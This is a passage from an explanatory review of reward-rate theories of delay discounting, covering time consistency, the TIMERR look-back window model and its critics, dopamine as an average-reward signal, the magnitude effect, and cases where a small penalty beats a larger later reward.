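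The two choosers always agree at the start of a trial, because k = 0.5 is 1/T_out for a two-second gap. But after 1.5 seconds of waiting, the hyperbolic chooser gives up on LL, while the rate maximiser still chooses it.

The three seconds already waited affect the rate maximiser's decision only because the same wait will recur on every future trial, which helps to determine what its time is worth. By always taking LL, it earns 0.370 units a second, so six more seconds are worth 2.22 units, less than the extra 2.5 that LL pays over SS. This comparison is the same at the start of the wait, three seconds in, and when SS is ready to collect.

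An observer who measured the rate maximiser's discounting during the wait would find that its k had changed. Three seconds in, the time outside the remaining delay is five seconds (the two-second gap plus the three seconds already spent), so k has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. With that k, SS is worth 1.67 and LL 1.85. The discount curve is hyperbolic whenever it is measured, but it becomes flatter as the wait goes on, and this keeps the choice the same.

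Reward-rate maximisation can therefore explain reversals between conditions, but not a change of mind from LL to SS within a single wait.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties of preferences. Preferences are stationary if the ranking of two rewards depends on the gap between them and not on how far away they are. They are time invariant if the ranking depends only on delays measured from the moment of decision. They are time consistent if the ranking of two rewards due on particular dates stays the same as those dates approach. Halevy proves that any two of these properties imply the third.

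Samuelson's exponential chooser, with a fixed δ, is stationary, time invariant and time consistent. The hyperbolic chooser with a fixed k is time invariant but not stationary, so it cannot be time consistent. In the table, the rate maximiser is time consistent but neither stationary nor time invariant. Adding three seconds to both delays changes its ranking, and it ranks delays of 2.5 and 8.5 seconds differently at the start of a trial than partway through one.

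This limits Ainslie's argument that a trader could exploit anyone whose discount curve is not exponential. The argument works against someone who applies the same curve at every moment, because their valuations cross as time passes. The rate maximiser's valuations do not cross, so the trader has no temporary fall in value to exploit. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity* (2017), argues that consistency has some intuitive appeal as a requirement on preferences but that stationarity has none. Millner and Heal (2018) use the same distinction to show that a group whose members have different discount rates can still make time-consistent collective choices.

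Fawcett and colleagues also separate the two kinds of reversal, and they criticise earlier writers for treating one as the mirror image of the other. Yet they conclude that an animal facing an endlessly repeated choice should switch from LL to SS as time passes, provided it knows that both rewards are still available. In their example, the rewards of 1 and 11 units start out 36 and 45 time units away. As the wait goes on, they divide each expected reward by the remaining delay. SS becomes the better option when it is about 2.6 time units away, and its rate is infinite at the moment of collection.

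The calculation wrongly leaves out the time the animal has already waited. An animal that knows both rewards have survived can ignore the risk it has already run, but it will have to wait through the full delay again on the next cycle, so the elapsed time still counts towards its long-run rate. Fawcett and colleagues' proof for repeated choices supports this. In that proof, the animal should maximise its reward minus the best long-run rate, γ*, for each unit of time. Neither γ* nor the nine units of time between the two rewards changes during the wait, so the amount subtracted for the extra wait for LL stays the same. If LL has the larger expected reward at the start, its advantage grows as both rewards become more certain. Learning that both have survived could therefore move an animal from SS to LL, but not from LL to SS. If the animal cannot tell whether the rewards are still there, Fawcett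 and colleagues agree that it should keep to its first choice.

They also report that most of the evidence shows animals becoming less patient as the smaller reward approaches. If so, the rate account with the correction no longer explains a real pattern of behaviour.

The evidence that the two kinds of reversal go together in people is weaker than textbooks suggest. Halevy asked first-year students at the University of British Columbia to choose between $100 immediately and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later, and then between the same sums four and five weeks away. Four weeks later, he asked them to choose again between the later pair of payments, which were now immediate and a week away. He also offered the same choices with a tenth of the money. More than half of the students were time consistent, but a quarter of those were not stationary. About half of the students who changed their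 minds had stationary preferences, so a fixed hyperbolic curve could not explain the change.

The students whose choices were consistent but not stationary resemble the rate maximiser, though Halevy suggests other reasons for their choices, including the feeling that any future payment is uncertain.

Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, tested changes of mind more directly. Their participants chose between a smaller, sooner sum and a larger, later one several weeks before the smaller sum was due, and again immediately before it was due. If people apply a fixed hyperbolic curve, those who change their minds should mostly switch from the larger, later sum to the smaller, sooner one. The results went against that prediction.

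When people or animals do give in as the smaller reward approaches, they are making a mistake under a rate account. The simplest candidate explanation is that the chooser treats the remaining wait as a new offer and forgets that the time already spent belongs to the same cycle. In the example, that would turn the third row of the table into the first.

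## Estimating the price of waiting from recent experience

The calculations so far have assumed that the chooser knows its outside rate. An experimenter can calculate that rate from the schedule, but a pigeon has to estimate it from its own experience. In *A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time*, Namboodiri, Mihalas and colleagues (2014) proposed that animals estimate what their time is worth from a limited stretch of the recent past. They called the theory Training-Integrated Maximized Estimation of Reinforcement Rate (TIMERR), and argue that the length of this stretch determines how patient an animal seems.

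### Looking back instead of ahead

An animal cannot maximise its future reward rate directly, because it does not know what offers are coming. Even if it did, there are 2^100 ways to make a hundred successive choices between two options, far too many to compare. Foraging theorists usually avoided this problem by assuming that the current trial repeats forever. Namboodiri and colleagues assume instead that the immediate future will resemble the immediate past.

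Suppose first that the animal remembers its whole session, in which it has earned a total reward R in a total time T. For each option it calculates

(R + r) / (T + t)

and picks the option with the highest result. Namboodiri and colleagues state that, if the environment's statistics do not change, this rule gives the highest possible reward rate after any number of trials. That is too strong. Suppose the first trial offers 1 unit after one second or 9 units after ten seconds, and the second trial offers only 1 unit after ten seconds. The rule takes the quick unit first, because 1 unit a second beats 0.9, and the animal ends with 2 units in 11 seconds. Waiting for the 9 units would have led to 10 units in 20 seconds.

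The rule works better in a long session. Once T is large, a single trial hardly changes R/T, and the rule comes close to choosing the option with the largest r − (R/T)t. Fawcett and colleagues showed that an animal should maximise this quantity, which is the reward minus the opportunity cost.

In one simulation, Namboodiri and colleagues scattered four kinds of offer at random through time, each appearing about once every five time units. The offers were 5 units of reward after a delay of 2 time units, 5 after 150, 0.1 after 100, and 0.0001 after 2. Choosers that used hyperbolic or exponential discount curves earned less than 0.05 units of reward per unit of time, even with the best parameters the researchers could find. These curves give every reward a positive value, so the choosers never skipped an offer. A chooser that accepted only the first kind of offer would earn about 0.7. In this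 environment, being able to skip offers affects earnings far more than using the right discount curve.

### The TIMERR rule

TIMERR replaces the whole session with a look-back window, T_ime, where "ime" stands for "in my experience". The animal first estimates its average reward rate over the window, a_est. For each option, it then calculates

(a_est T_ime + r) / (T_ime + t)

which is its reward rate over the window and the coming wait combined. It picks the option with the highest rate, but if every option comes out below a_est, it skips them all.

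As before, equating this with the rate for an immediate reward v gives the subjective value:

(a_est T_ime + v) / T_ime = (a_est T_ime + r) / (T_ime + t)

Solving for v gives

v = (r − a_est t) / (1 + t/T_ime)

This is the rate maximiser's formula with a_est in place of ρ_out and T_ime in place of T_out. T_out depends on the animal's surroundings, but T_ime depends on how the animal uses its memory, so two animals with the same schedule and past earnings could discount at different rates.

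Namboodiri, Mihalas and colleagues (2013) gave an example in an earlier preprint of the same title. An animal that usually earns 1 unit an hour can choose between 2 units in one hour (SS) and 20 units in 15 hours (LL).

| Look-back window | Combined rate with SS / LL | Value of SS / LL | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1.09 / 1.20 | 0.91 / 2.00 | LL |
| 2.5 hours | 1.29 / 1.29 | 0.71 / 0.71 | equal |
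| 1 hour | 1.50 / 1.31 | 0.50 / 0.31 | SS |

As the window grows without limit, the values approach 1 and 5, which are the rewards minus the opportunity cost. If the choice comes up only once, LL is better. An animal that takes SS has 2 units after an hour and can earn another 14 in the remaining 14 hours, for a total of 16, while LL gives 20. An animal with a window shorter than 2.5 hours would wrongly choose SS.

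The window at which the two options are equally good is

T_ime = (r_SS t_LL − r_LL t_SS) / [(r_LL − r_SS) − a_est (t_LL − t_SS)]

or 10/4 = 2.5 hours in the example. If the animal's past earnings were 1.2 units an hour, it would need a window of more than 8.3 hours to choose LL. Above about 1.29 units an hour, no window would be long enough, because the extra 14 hours would cost more than the extra 18 units.

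A longer window makes an animal more tolerant of delay only if its estimate of the past reward rate stays the same. An animal that has earned 1 unit an hour over a five-hour window would choose the larger, later reward. If it looked back ten hours, to a time when food was more plentiful, it might find an average of 1.3 units an hour and choose the smaller, sooner reward.

The length of the window, T_ime, affects take-or-leave decisions only by changing the estimate, a_est. For a given a_est, the combined rate is higher than a_est whenever r/t is, whatever the value of T_ime.

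### Why the window has an end

Namboodiri and colleagues give three reasons for averaging over a finite window. The environment changes, so an average that includes last winter is a poor guide to what an hour is worth in summer. Keeping track of a long history also takes more memory and computation than an animal can spare. Finally, no animal can go without food indefinitely, even for a meal that would give it the best long-term rate. Waiting 100 days for 100,000 units of food gives ten times the rate of waiting a tenth of a day for 10 units, but the animal would starve before the food arrived.

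Changing conditions and limited memory are reasons to estimate the reward rate over a short period. The danger of starving is a separate reason to avoid long waits, and it applies even to an animal with perfect memory. In the preprint's example, an animal that needs 2 units of food every ten hours should not wait 15 hours for LL. A short window would prevent that wait but could make the animal's estimate of the reward rate unreliable. Namboodiri and colleagues therefore consider a version in which hunger reduces the T_ime in the value formula without shortening the animal's memory. In that version, steep discounting no longer implies a short memory, which weakens the theory's most distinctive claim.

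It is also unclear why the memory window should appear in the value formula. An animal could estimate its background rate from the past hour and still value a one-off reward at r − a_est t. TIMERR links memory to patience by assuming that the animal tries to maximise its reward rate over the window and the wait together.

The window can fade gradually instead of ending at a sharp cutoff. In the preprint, each reward r raises the estimate by 2r/T_ime, and the estimate decays by a factor of e^(−2s/T_ime) over the next s seconds. The animal has to remember only its current estimate, not a list of past rewards. Suppose it receives 5 units every 50 seconds, an average of 0.1 units a second. With a 100-second window, its estimate swings between about 0.06 and 0.16. With a ten-second window, it jumps to 1 after each reward and falls almost to zero before the next. Namboodiri and colleagues therefore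 predict that animals with short windows will choose less consistently as well as discount more steeply.

The best window length depends on the environment. The window should be shorter than the time over which conditions change, and longer when rewards take longer to arrive. It can also be short when rewards are very regular or very plentiful, because looking further back adds little information. In their review, Namboodiri and colleagues conclude that abnormally steep discounting may sometimes be the best response to the environment a person perceives rather than a sign of a disorder. But if very stable and very unstable environments both favour short windows, steep discounting in either is weak evidence for the theory unless someone measures the window separately.

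A flexible window can also help explain questionnaire answers. If people look back over a longer window when a question involves a longer delay, their fitted k should fall as delays increase. Fitted k did fall this way in the answers to Thaler's $15 question, which a fixed outside time could not explain. However, a window that changes from question to question could fit almost any set of answers.

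### Why long delays might seem compressed

Choosing between delayed rewards requires some sense of how long the delays are. People can easily tell one second from two, but not 100 seconds from 101. Several earlier theories used this to explain preference reversals, arguing that two distant rewards seem to arrive at almost the same time, so the larger one is more attractive. Namboodiri and colleagues instead derive how animals perceive time from how they evaluate rewards.

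They assume that the brain represents a delay t as a perceived time τ, such that value divided by perceived time equals the amount by which the offer's reward rate exceeds the past rate:

v/τ = r/t − a_est

Substituting TIMERR's formula for v gives

τ = t / (1 + t/T_ime)

Perceived time grows more slowly than clock time and never exceeds T_ime. With a ten-second window, delays of 40 and 50 seconds become 8.0 and 8.3, which are hard to tell apart. With a 100-second window, they become 28.6 and 33.3. Namboodiri and colleagues point out that an upper limit would allow neurons, whose firing rates are limited, to represent very long delays. But rate maximisation does not require this relation between value and perceived time. The TIMERR choice rule uses the actual delay t, so an animal with an accurate clock could follow it.

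Researchers often study perceived time with bisection experiments, in which a person or animal learns a short and a long interval and then judges which of the two other intervals are closer to. The midpoint is the interval that subjects are equally likely to put in either group. Suppose the reference intervals are 2 and 8 seconds and T_ime is ten seconds. The perceived times are

2 / 1.2 = 1.67 and 8 / 1.8 = 4.44

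and halfway between them is 3.06. Converting this back to clock time gives 3.06/(1 − 3.06/10), or 4.4 seconds. A very long window would put the midpoint at the arithmetic mean of 5 seconds, and a very short one would bring it close to the harmonic mean of 3.2.

Many experiments have found midpoints near the geometric mean, which here is 4 seconds. TIMERR gives the geometric mean only when its window, T_ime, equals that mean, so the window would have to change with each new pair of intervals. Namboodiri and colleagues cite a reanalysis in which midpoints ranged from the harmonic to the arithmetic mean. TIMERR can fit any midpoint in that range by adjusting the window, so these findings do little to test it.

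The theory also makes predictions about errors. With some simple assumptions about noise in the brain, the error in judging an interval, as a fraction of its length, is approximately

k_n (1 + t/T_ime) + c (1 + t/T_ime)² / t

where k_n is noise that grows with perceived time and c is a constant amount of noise. The relative error falls at first, then stays fairly level, and rises again for long intervals. A longer window extends the level part, which corresponds to the common finding that timing errors grow in proportion to the interval. In Namboodiri and colleagues' simulation, a 300-second window kept the relative error nearly constant over a wide range. But the same window would put the midpoint between 2 and 8 seconds at 4.97, almost the arithmetic mean. TIMERR therefore has difficulty explaining, with one window, both proportional errors and midpoints near the geometric mean.

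### Evidence on impulsivity, timing and memory

The theory predicts that people who discount steeply also judge time less accurately. Namboodiri and colleagues cite 2007 and 2008 studies by Marc Wittmann and colleagues in which impulsive people made larger timing errors and stopped too early when reproducing intervals. Baumann and Odum found in 2012 that steeper discounters had lower midpoints in a bisection task. Both findings are in the direction expected from a shorter window.

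In these correlations, people with better timing tend to be more willing to wait. This counts against the idea that poor timing causes preference reversals by making distant delays hard to tell apart. If that were the cause, as Namboodiri and colleagues argue in their review, people with better timing should notice the extra delay more and be less willing to wait. But poor attention could make people both impatient and inaccurate at timing, so the correlations do not show that a short look-back window is responsible.

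The evidence on memory is also indirect. Several studies have found that people with better working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind for a short time, discount less steeply. In 2011, Warren Bickel and colleagues reported that working-memory training reduced discounting in people with stimulant addictions. This is better evidence than a correlation, but working memory has many uses, and the result doesn't show that training lengthened the period over which people average their rewards. Other experiments have found that people adjust how much weight they give to past outcomes as conditions change, which suggests that the averaging period can vary but doesn't link it to patience.

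Nearly all of this work predates TIMERR, so the theory explains these results after the fact. In their 2014 review, Namboodiri and colleagues called its central prediction, that changing the look-back window will change discounting, "as yet untested". In 2025, Sutlief and colleagues still described the length of that window, T_ime, as a free parameter to be fitted, but it cannot explain an animal's patience if it is inferred from that patience.

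A direct test would have to measure the window independently, such as from how strongly rewards at different points in the past affect whether an animal accepts an offer. An experimenter could then try to change the window by making the reward rate more or less stable without changing its average. If TIMERR is right, discounting and timing should both change by the amounts it predicts for the new window.

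### Dopamine as a signal of average reward

If animals use an average reward rate to make decisions, something in the brain must track it. In 2007, Yael Niv and colleagues proposed that this is the role of tonic dopamine, the slowly changing background level of the chemical, as opposed to the brief bursts that accompany unexpected rewards. Mikhael, Lai and Gershman (2021), in *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine*, trace the proposal to the observation that animals with high dopamine levels respond faster and more vigorously.

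Opportunity cost can explain why speed should depend on average reward. Suppose that completing an action in x seconds takes effort worth C/x, so that acting faster costs more. At an average reward rate of ρ, those x seconds also have an opportunity cost of ρx. The total, C/x + ρx, is smallest when

x = √(C/ρ)

so an animal should act twice as fast when the average reward rate is four times as high. If the same dopamine signal also supplied a_est, raising it should make animals discount delayed rewards more steeply.

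Namboodiri and colleagues cite evidence from timing that they regard as consistent with their theory, TIMERR. Animals produce intervals that are too short when given drugs that mimic dopamine, and too long when given drugs that block it. However, perceived time in TIMERR depends on the window over which the animal estimates past reward (T_ime), not on the estimate itself (a_est). A higher estimate would therefore affect timing only if the animal also shortened its window when rewards seemed plentiful, as the theory predicts.

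According to another theory, tonic dopamine signals how precise the brain's information is. When people with untreated Parkinson's disease, who have low dopamine, learn intervals of different lengths and then reproduce them, they make the short ones too long and the long ones too short. Medication that restores dopamine corrects this. The precision theory explains this pattern better than a slow internal clock does, because people with less precise memories of each interval should rely more on the average of all the intervals they have learned. A slow clock would make all the intervals too long.

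Mikhael and colleagues combine the two theories. They propose that dopamine signals average reward, and that animals try harder to be precise when precision would bring more reward. Their model predicts that animals will judge time more precisely when rewards are plentiful, provided that precision helps to obtain them. But TIMERR predicts less precise timing in those conditions, because plentiful rewards favour a shorter window.

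### Counting the same reward twice

Tanya Marton and Marshall Hussain Shuler co-wrote both the TIMERR paper and a later paper by Sutlief and colleagues that criticises how TIMERR estimates the outside rate. When an animal's recent rewards include some from the option it is now considering, a_est is higher than the outside rate. Sutlief and colleagues argue that this makes the animal too impatient, both in choices between two offers and in take-or-leave decisions.

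The repeated choice between 2.5 units after 2.5 seconds (SS) and 5 units after 8.5 seconds (LL) shows how this can happen. With six unrewarded seconds between choices, the outside rate is zero and LL gives the higher global rate. An animal that always takes LL receives 5 units every 14.5 seconds. If its window is also 14.5 seconds, it contains exactly one of those rewards, and the TIMERR rule gives

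SS: (5 + 2.5) / (14.5 + 2.5) = 0.441
LL: (5 + 5) / (14.5 + 8.5) = 0.435

so the animal switches to SS, which is a mistake. If it had left the earlier LL reward out of its estimate, the rates would have been 0.147 and 0.217, and it would have kept choosing LL.

The mistake comes from mixing the two equivalent formulas for subjective value, r − ρ_g t and (r − ρ_out t)/(1 + t/T_out). The TIMERR animal in this example subtracts at the global rate and then also divides, so it counts part of the opportunity cost of waiting twice. The division matters less with a longer window, so if a_est stays at the global rate of 0.345, the animal will correctly choose LL once its window exceeds about 20 seconds.

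The objection is weaker for take-or-leave decisions. An offer that beats the outside rate also beats the global rate, as snails did for the bird in the earlier example. The animal should therefore make the same decision whichever average it uses.

A short window can still lead to mistakes, because the estimate rises sharply after each reward. Just after eating, the animal with a ten-second window and an average income of 0.1 units a second would estimate its income at 1 unit a second. It would turn down an offer worth 0.5 units a second, but accept the same offer ten seconds later. A full stomach could also make the animal refuse the offer, so an experiment testing for this pattern would need rewards too small to satisfy its hunger.

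## Why larger rewards seem to be discounted less

A courier who queues for an hour gives up an hour of deliveries, whether she is waiting for $50 or $500. In reward-rate accounts, the opportunity cost of a wait depends on its length and on what the chooser could earn elsewhere, not on the size of the reward. This cost is a larger fraction of a small reward than of a large one. An observer who expresses subjective value as a fraction of the reward will therefore find that larger rewards are discounted less (the magnitude effect), even though the chooser treats large and small rewards the same way.

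Namboodiri and colleagues plot the effect for an animal with a look-back window (T_ime) of 100 time units and an estimated past reward rate (a_est) of 0.05. If it waits 50 time units, it gives up 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 units of reward. The TIMERR formula subtracts that amount from the reward and divides the remainder by 1 + 50/100, or 1.5.

| Reward | Reward minus opportunity cost | Subjective value | Fraction of reward remaining | Fitted k |
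|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 17.5 | 11.67 | 0.58 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 97.5 | 65.00 | 0.65 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 997.5 | 665.00 | 0.67 | 0.010 |

The fraction cannot rise above 1/1.5, or 0.67, because the division reduces every reward by the same proportion. Most of the effect therefore occurs among rewards only a few times larger than the opportunity cost. Doubling the reward from 10 to 20 raises the fraction by 8 percentage points, but increasing it tenfold from 100 to 1,000 raises the fraction by only 1.5 points. The formula predicts that larger losses are discounted more steeply than smaller ones.

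### How outside reward and time should change the effect

The rate maximiser's discount function gives the size of the effect directly. For a smaller reward r_1 and a larger reward r_2 at the same delay, the remaining fractions differ by

R_out × (1/r_1 − 1/r_2) × t/(T_out + t)

If the chooser earns nothing elsewhere, R_out is zero and the effect disappears. Sutlief and colleagues derive three further predictions, which the table illustrates for rewards of 10 and 20 units after a delay of 50.

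| Outside time | Outside reward | Fraction of 10 remaining | Fraction of 20 remaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.042 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.050 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

The effect should shrink if an experimenter reduces the outside reward, or lengthens the outside time without adding reward. It should grow if the outside reward and outside time increase in proportion, so that the outside rate stays the same. This last prediction is the most distinctive, because the chooser becomes more patient overall while the difference in discounting between large and small rewards widens.

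Sutlief and colleagues present these as predictions for future experiments. The studies they cite found that animals discount more steeply when the intervals between trials are shorter. That fits the account, but it doesn't show whether the difference in discounting between large and small rewards also changes.

### Pigeons, hens and people

People show the magnitude effect reliably. Green, Myerson and McFadden (1997), in *Rate of temporal discounting decreases with amount of reward*, found it with hypothetical delayed rewards ranging from $100 to $100,000. Other researchers have found it with health outcomes, candy and vacations, according to *On Four Types of Devaluation of Outcomes Due to Their Costs*. The effect also appeared in *A concurrent-choice analysis of amount-dependent temporal discounting*, where Kinloch and White asked people how strongly they preferred one option to the other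 instead of adjusting one sum until people were indifferent.

In animals, the result depends on the procedure. Namboodiri and colleagues cite several experiments with an adjustable immediate reward in which animals discounted large and small delayed rewards equally steeply. They argue that this is what TIMERR predicts, because an animal working for large rewards also has a high past reward rate. If a_est is always some constant c times the reward on offer, the discount function becomes

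D(t) = (1 − ct) / (1 + t/T_ime)

and the size of the reward has dropped out. Sutlief and colleagues' version of the account gives the same result more simply, because an animal that gets no food between trials has no opportunity cost.

On either version, the effect should return if the experimenter mixes large and small rewards in one session. The animal then has a single past reward rate for both sizes, and the large rewards raise the opportunity cost of waiting for the small ones. Holt made this kind of comparison with pigeons in 2019, using 8 and 32 food pellets. According to a summary on the Behaviorist Book Club website, the birds discounted both amounts equally. If the summary is accurate, the result counts against both versions.

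Other experiments have found the effect with a procedure called concurrent chains. The animal pecks at two keys, each of which occasionally leads to its own delay and amount of food, and its preference is measured by how it divides its pecks between them. Pigeons showed no magnitude effect when both keys led to the same amount of food. But when Grace, Sargisson and White varied amount and delay together in 2012, the birds discounted the larger amount less steeply. *A Magnitude Effect in Temporal Discounting with Hens* reports the same result for hens choosing between 1 second and 4.5 seconds of access to grain, after delays of 2 to 28 seconds.

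Namboodiri and colleagues explain that when amount and delay both vary, the past reward rate no longer rises in proportion to the reward, so the two don't cancel. The explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it would also have predicted an effect in Holt's pigeons.

The comparison between species is a more serious problem. Waiting is more likely to have an opportunity cost for an animal in an experiment than for someone answering a question about money. If opportunity cost causes the magnitude effect, it should be easier to find in animals than in people.

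### Curved utility and costly imagination

In 1992, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec proposed that the effect comes from the way people value money, not from how they treat time. On this view, people discount the utility of a sum, meaning how much it matters to them, instead of the sum itself. An immediate amount v is then worth as much as a delayed amount r when

u(v) = D(t) × u(r)

For a utility function to produce the magnitude effect, utility must respond more strongly to percentage changes when sums are large. Diminishing marginal utility alone does not guarantee this. If utility is the square root of the sum and a delay halves utility, the delayed sum is worth a quarter of its face value now, whether it is $100 or $10,000. By contrast, the invented function u(x) = x + 10√x does produce the effect. If a delay halves utility, $100 is worth about $38 now, or 38% of its face value,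 and $10,000 is worth about $4,807, or 48%.

Evidence from gambles counts against curved utility as the sole explanation. If someone values a chance p of winning r at p × u(r), the same equation applies with p in place of D(t), so larger uncertain rewards should also be discounted less steeply than smaller ones. But *On Four Types of Devaluation of Outcomes Due to Their Costs* reports that experiments consistently find them discounted more steeply. The rate account doesn't explain this either. If a gamble pays out immediately, it has no opportunity cost, so the size of the prize should make no difference. Namboodiri and colleagues left curved utility out of TIMERR for simplicity and say that it could be added, so the two explanations are compatible.

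Gershman and Bhui (2020), in *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, propose that people discount delayed rewards because they cannot imagine them clearly. They build on a model by the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, in which imagining a future reward gives only a noisy impression, s, of its value. The noise increases with delay. A sensible chooser corrects for it by moving the estimate towards the average value of rewards in general, which the model sets at zero. The best estimate is then

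s / (1 + kt), where k = σ_ε²/σ_u²

Here σ_ε² is the variance of the noise added by each unit of delay, and σ_u² is the variance of reward values. The result is Mazur's hyperbola, although the chooser has no preference for earlier rewards and loses nothing by waiting.

Gershman and Bhui add that people can imagine a reward more precisely by making a mental effort, which is more worthwhile when the reward is large. With the best amount of effort,

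k = 1/(β|r|)

where β measures how strongly effort responds to the size of the reward. Doubling a reward therefore halves k. Unlike the rate account, this model sets no lower limit on k as rewards grow.

The model also predicts that people will choose less randomly when rewards are large, because they imagine large rewards more precisely. Gershman and Bhui found this pattern in choices by 1,284 people, and their model fitted those choices better than several standard discount functions. In a new experiment with 221 people, choices were again less random for larger rewards, but a more flexible hyperbolic function fitted the choices best.

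They also reanalysed an experiment in which Ballard and colleagues asked some of the 1,382 participants to justify their choices. Those who were asked were more patient, especially with small rewards. If people already think hard about large sums, having to give reasons should mainly change how they treat small ones. A fixed opportunity cost doesn't explain this result, since justifying a choice doesn't change what people could earn while they wait.

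### Stating the interest rate

Read, Frederick and Scholten (2012), in *DRIFT*, tested whether the effect depends on how the experimenter describes the later payment. Participants made hypothetical choices between taking $700 or $70,000 now and receiving more in one to ten years. Some saw the gain in dollars, such as an extra $5,600 for investing $70,000 for a year. Others saw the same offer as 8% annual interest.

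In the first experiment, 373 people completed the questions. When they saw the gains in dollars, they chose to wait 34 percentage points more often for the large sum than for the small one. When they saw an interest rate, the difference fell to 16 points, mainly because they were more patient with the small sum. For a one-year wait, they invested the $700 in 45% of choices when they saw a rate and in about 23% when they saw dollars.

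In a second experiment, the difference was 35 points with dollar amounts, 21 with the total percentage gain and 12 with the annual rate. Read and colleagues suggest that dollar amounts draw attention to the absolute gain, which is a hundred times larger for $70,000 than for $700, while an interest rate draws attention to a figure that is the same for both.

A rate maximiser also cares about the absolute gain, because they compare the extra reward with the extra time. If waiting a year costs them $100, they should turn down an extra $56 on $700 and accept an extra $5,600 on $70,000. The rate account therefore predicts the large effect found when people see the offer in dollars, but not the smaller one found when they see the same offer as a percentage.

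In a third experiment, the difference between the large and small sums was 35 points when participants saw only the dollar gain, 23 when they saw both the dollar gain and the interest rate, and 13 when they saw only the rate. Adding the rate reduced the effect by a third even though participants could still see the dollar gain. A defender of the account could say that people can't easily work out the dollar gain from an interest rate, but that wouldn't explain this reduction.

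The wording also changed how people responded to longer delays. At a constant 8% compound interest, $700 earns $56 over one year, an average of $61 a year over three years and $81 a year over ten. A rate maximiser making a one-off choice should therefore be more willing to invest for longer. But when people in the second experiment saw annual rates, the share of choices to invest the $700 fell from 50% for one year to 43% for three and 39% for ten.

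### A fixed cost without lost income

Stating the interest rate does not entirely remove the magnitude effect, so a fixed cost of waiting could still explain part of it. In questions about money, however, it is hard to say what that cost is. Sutlief and colleagues attribute people's shallower discounting, relative to animals, to the lack of an opportunity cost. But without that cost, their formula predicts no magnitude effect, and people show one with both real and hypothetical payments.

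Interest on savings doesn't explain why larger rewards seem to be discounted less. Someone who could earn 3% at a bank gives up $3 by waiting a year for $100 and $300 by waiting a year for $10,000. This cost is the same share of every sum, so it would lead people to discount all of them at the same rate.

Namboodiri and colleagues suggest two other ways a fixed cost might enter. One is that people may treat a hypothetical question as one of a series and use the average reward rate of the options in front of them as their opportunity cost. But that average rises in proportion to the sums in the question, so the effect should cancel out, as Namboodiri and colleagues argue it does for pigeons. The suggestion would work only if people carried over an average from other questions or from everyday life.

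They also suggest that people expect a delayed reward to shrink by a fixed amount over time. If someone leaves a bag of 100 candies in a hallway and 20 people pass by, each with an even chance of taking one, about 90 candies will be left. A bag of 1,000 would also lose about ten, a much smaller share. This produces a magnitude effect, but it is a strange way to think about a promised payment. The more obvious risk is that the whole payment will never arrive, which would reduce the expected value of every sum by the same percentage. Namboodiri and colleagues say they do not know why people would apply the candy model to promised payments.

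Read and colleagues offer a more ordinary fixed cost: cashing a cheque takes about as much trouble for $100 as for $100,000.

Thaler's questions about sums due in a year allow a rough estimate of how large a fixed cost would have to be. The rate formula reproduces the average answers for $60 and $350 if a year's waiting costs about $41 and the outside time is 4.3 years. The table shows what the formula predicts for $4,000 with these values, alongside the predictions of Gershman and Bhui's model with β set to match the first answer.

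| Sum due in a year | Average answer | Rate formula | Costly imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| $350 | $250 | $250 | $231 |
| $4,000 | $3,000 | $3,208 | $3,828 |

The rate formula comes closer for the largest sum, although it has two adjustable parameters and Gershman and Bhui's model has one. The rate formula's advantage is that it sets a lower limit on k. Gershman and Bhui's model would need another source of discounting to do the same, which they allow for.

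But $41 a year is far less than most people earn. If waiting cost Thaler's respondents their actual income, they should have been willing to pay to avoid all three delayed sums. The figure also doesn't fit other delays. At $41 a year, people should ask for about $465 in ten years to match $15 now, but the median answer to Thaler's question was $100. A one-off inconvenience worth $41 doesn't fit either, because people asked for only $5 extra to wait a month. Any fixed cost behind these answers must grow with delay, but much more slowly than lost income would.

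## Losses, and choosing a small penalty over a larger later reward

In the task that Namboodiri and colleagues use to introduce their theory, a chooser sometimes has to decide between losing one cent after one second and gaining ten cents after 100 seconds. If this choice came up only once and the chooser had nothing else to do, it should take the ten cents. But other trials include a third option, worth $5, which the chooser cannot collect while waiting for the ten cents. Taking the one-cent loss gets it to the next trial 99 seconds sooner.

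### When the penalty is the better choice

If the chooser's time is worth ρ dollars a second, the two options are worth

−0.01 − ρ × 1 and 0.10 − ρ × 100

after subtracting the cost of the time they take. The penalty comes out ahead when

ρ > 0.11/99

which is about $0.0011 a second, or $4 an hour. This is the earlier rule for SS and LL options, with a penalty in place of the smaller reward. Nothing in that rule requires the sooner outcome to be a gain.

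The chooser has to learn what its time is worth. One that remembers its whole session, with total reward R and total time T, compares (R − 0.01)/(T + 1) with (R + 0.10)/(T + 100). It pays the cent when

R > (0.11T + 1.1)/99

At the start of the session the going rate R is zero, so the chooser takes the ten cents. Once it has earned $5, it pays the cent every time, unless about 75 minutes of the session have passed without another large reward. A chooser that uses the TIMERR rule, which has a limited look-back window T_ime, pays the cent only if the going rate is above 0.0011 + 0.011/T_ime dollars per second. Shorter windows raise this threshold, and with a ten-second window it is 0.0022, twice what it would be with an unlimited window.

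A model that discounts each option separately has to take the ten cents. It multiplies the gain by one positive fraction and the loss by another, and no value of k or δ can make the first result negative or the second positive. (Models that discount the whole future stream of rewards can also accept the penalty.)

Namboodiri and colleagues simulated this task with four choosers. One used the whole-session rule. The others used hyperbolic discounting, exponential discounting, and a two-parameter version of exponential discounting that takes an extra fixed fraction off anything delayed. Each trial offered two of the three options at random, and the chooser had to take one. The researchers repeated the 100-trial run ten times. The whole-session rule earned reward at more than ten times the rate of the discounting models, even when those models were tuned to perform as well as they could.

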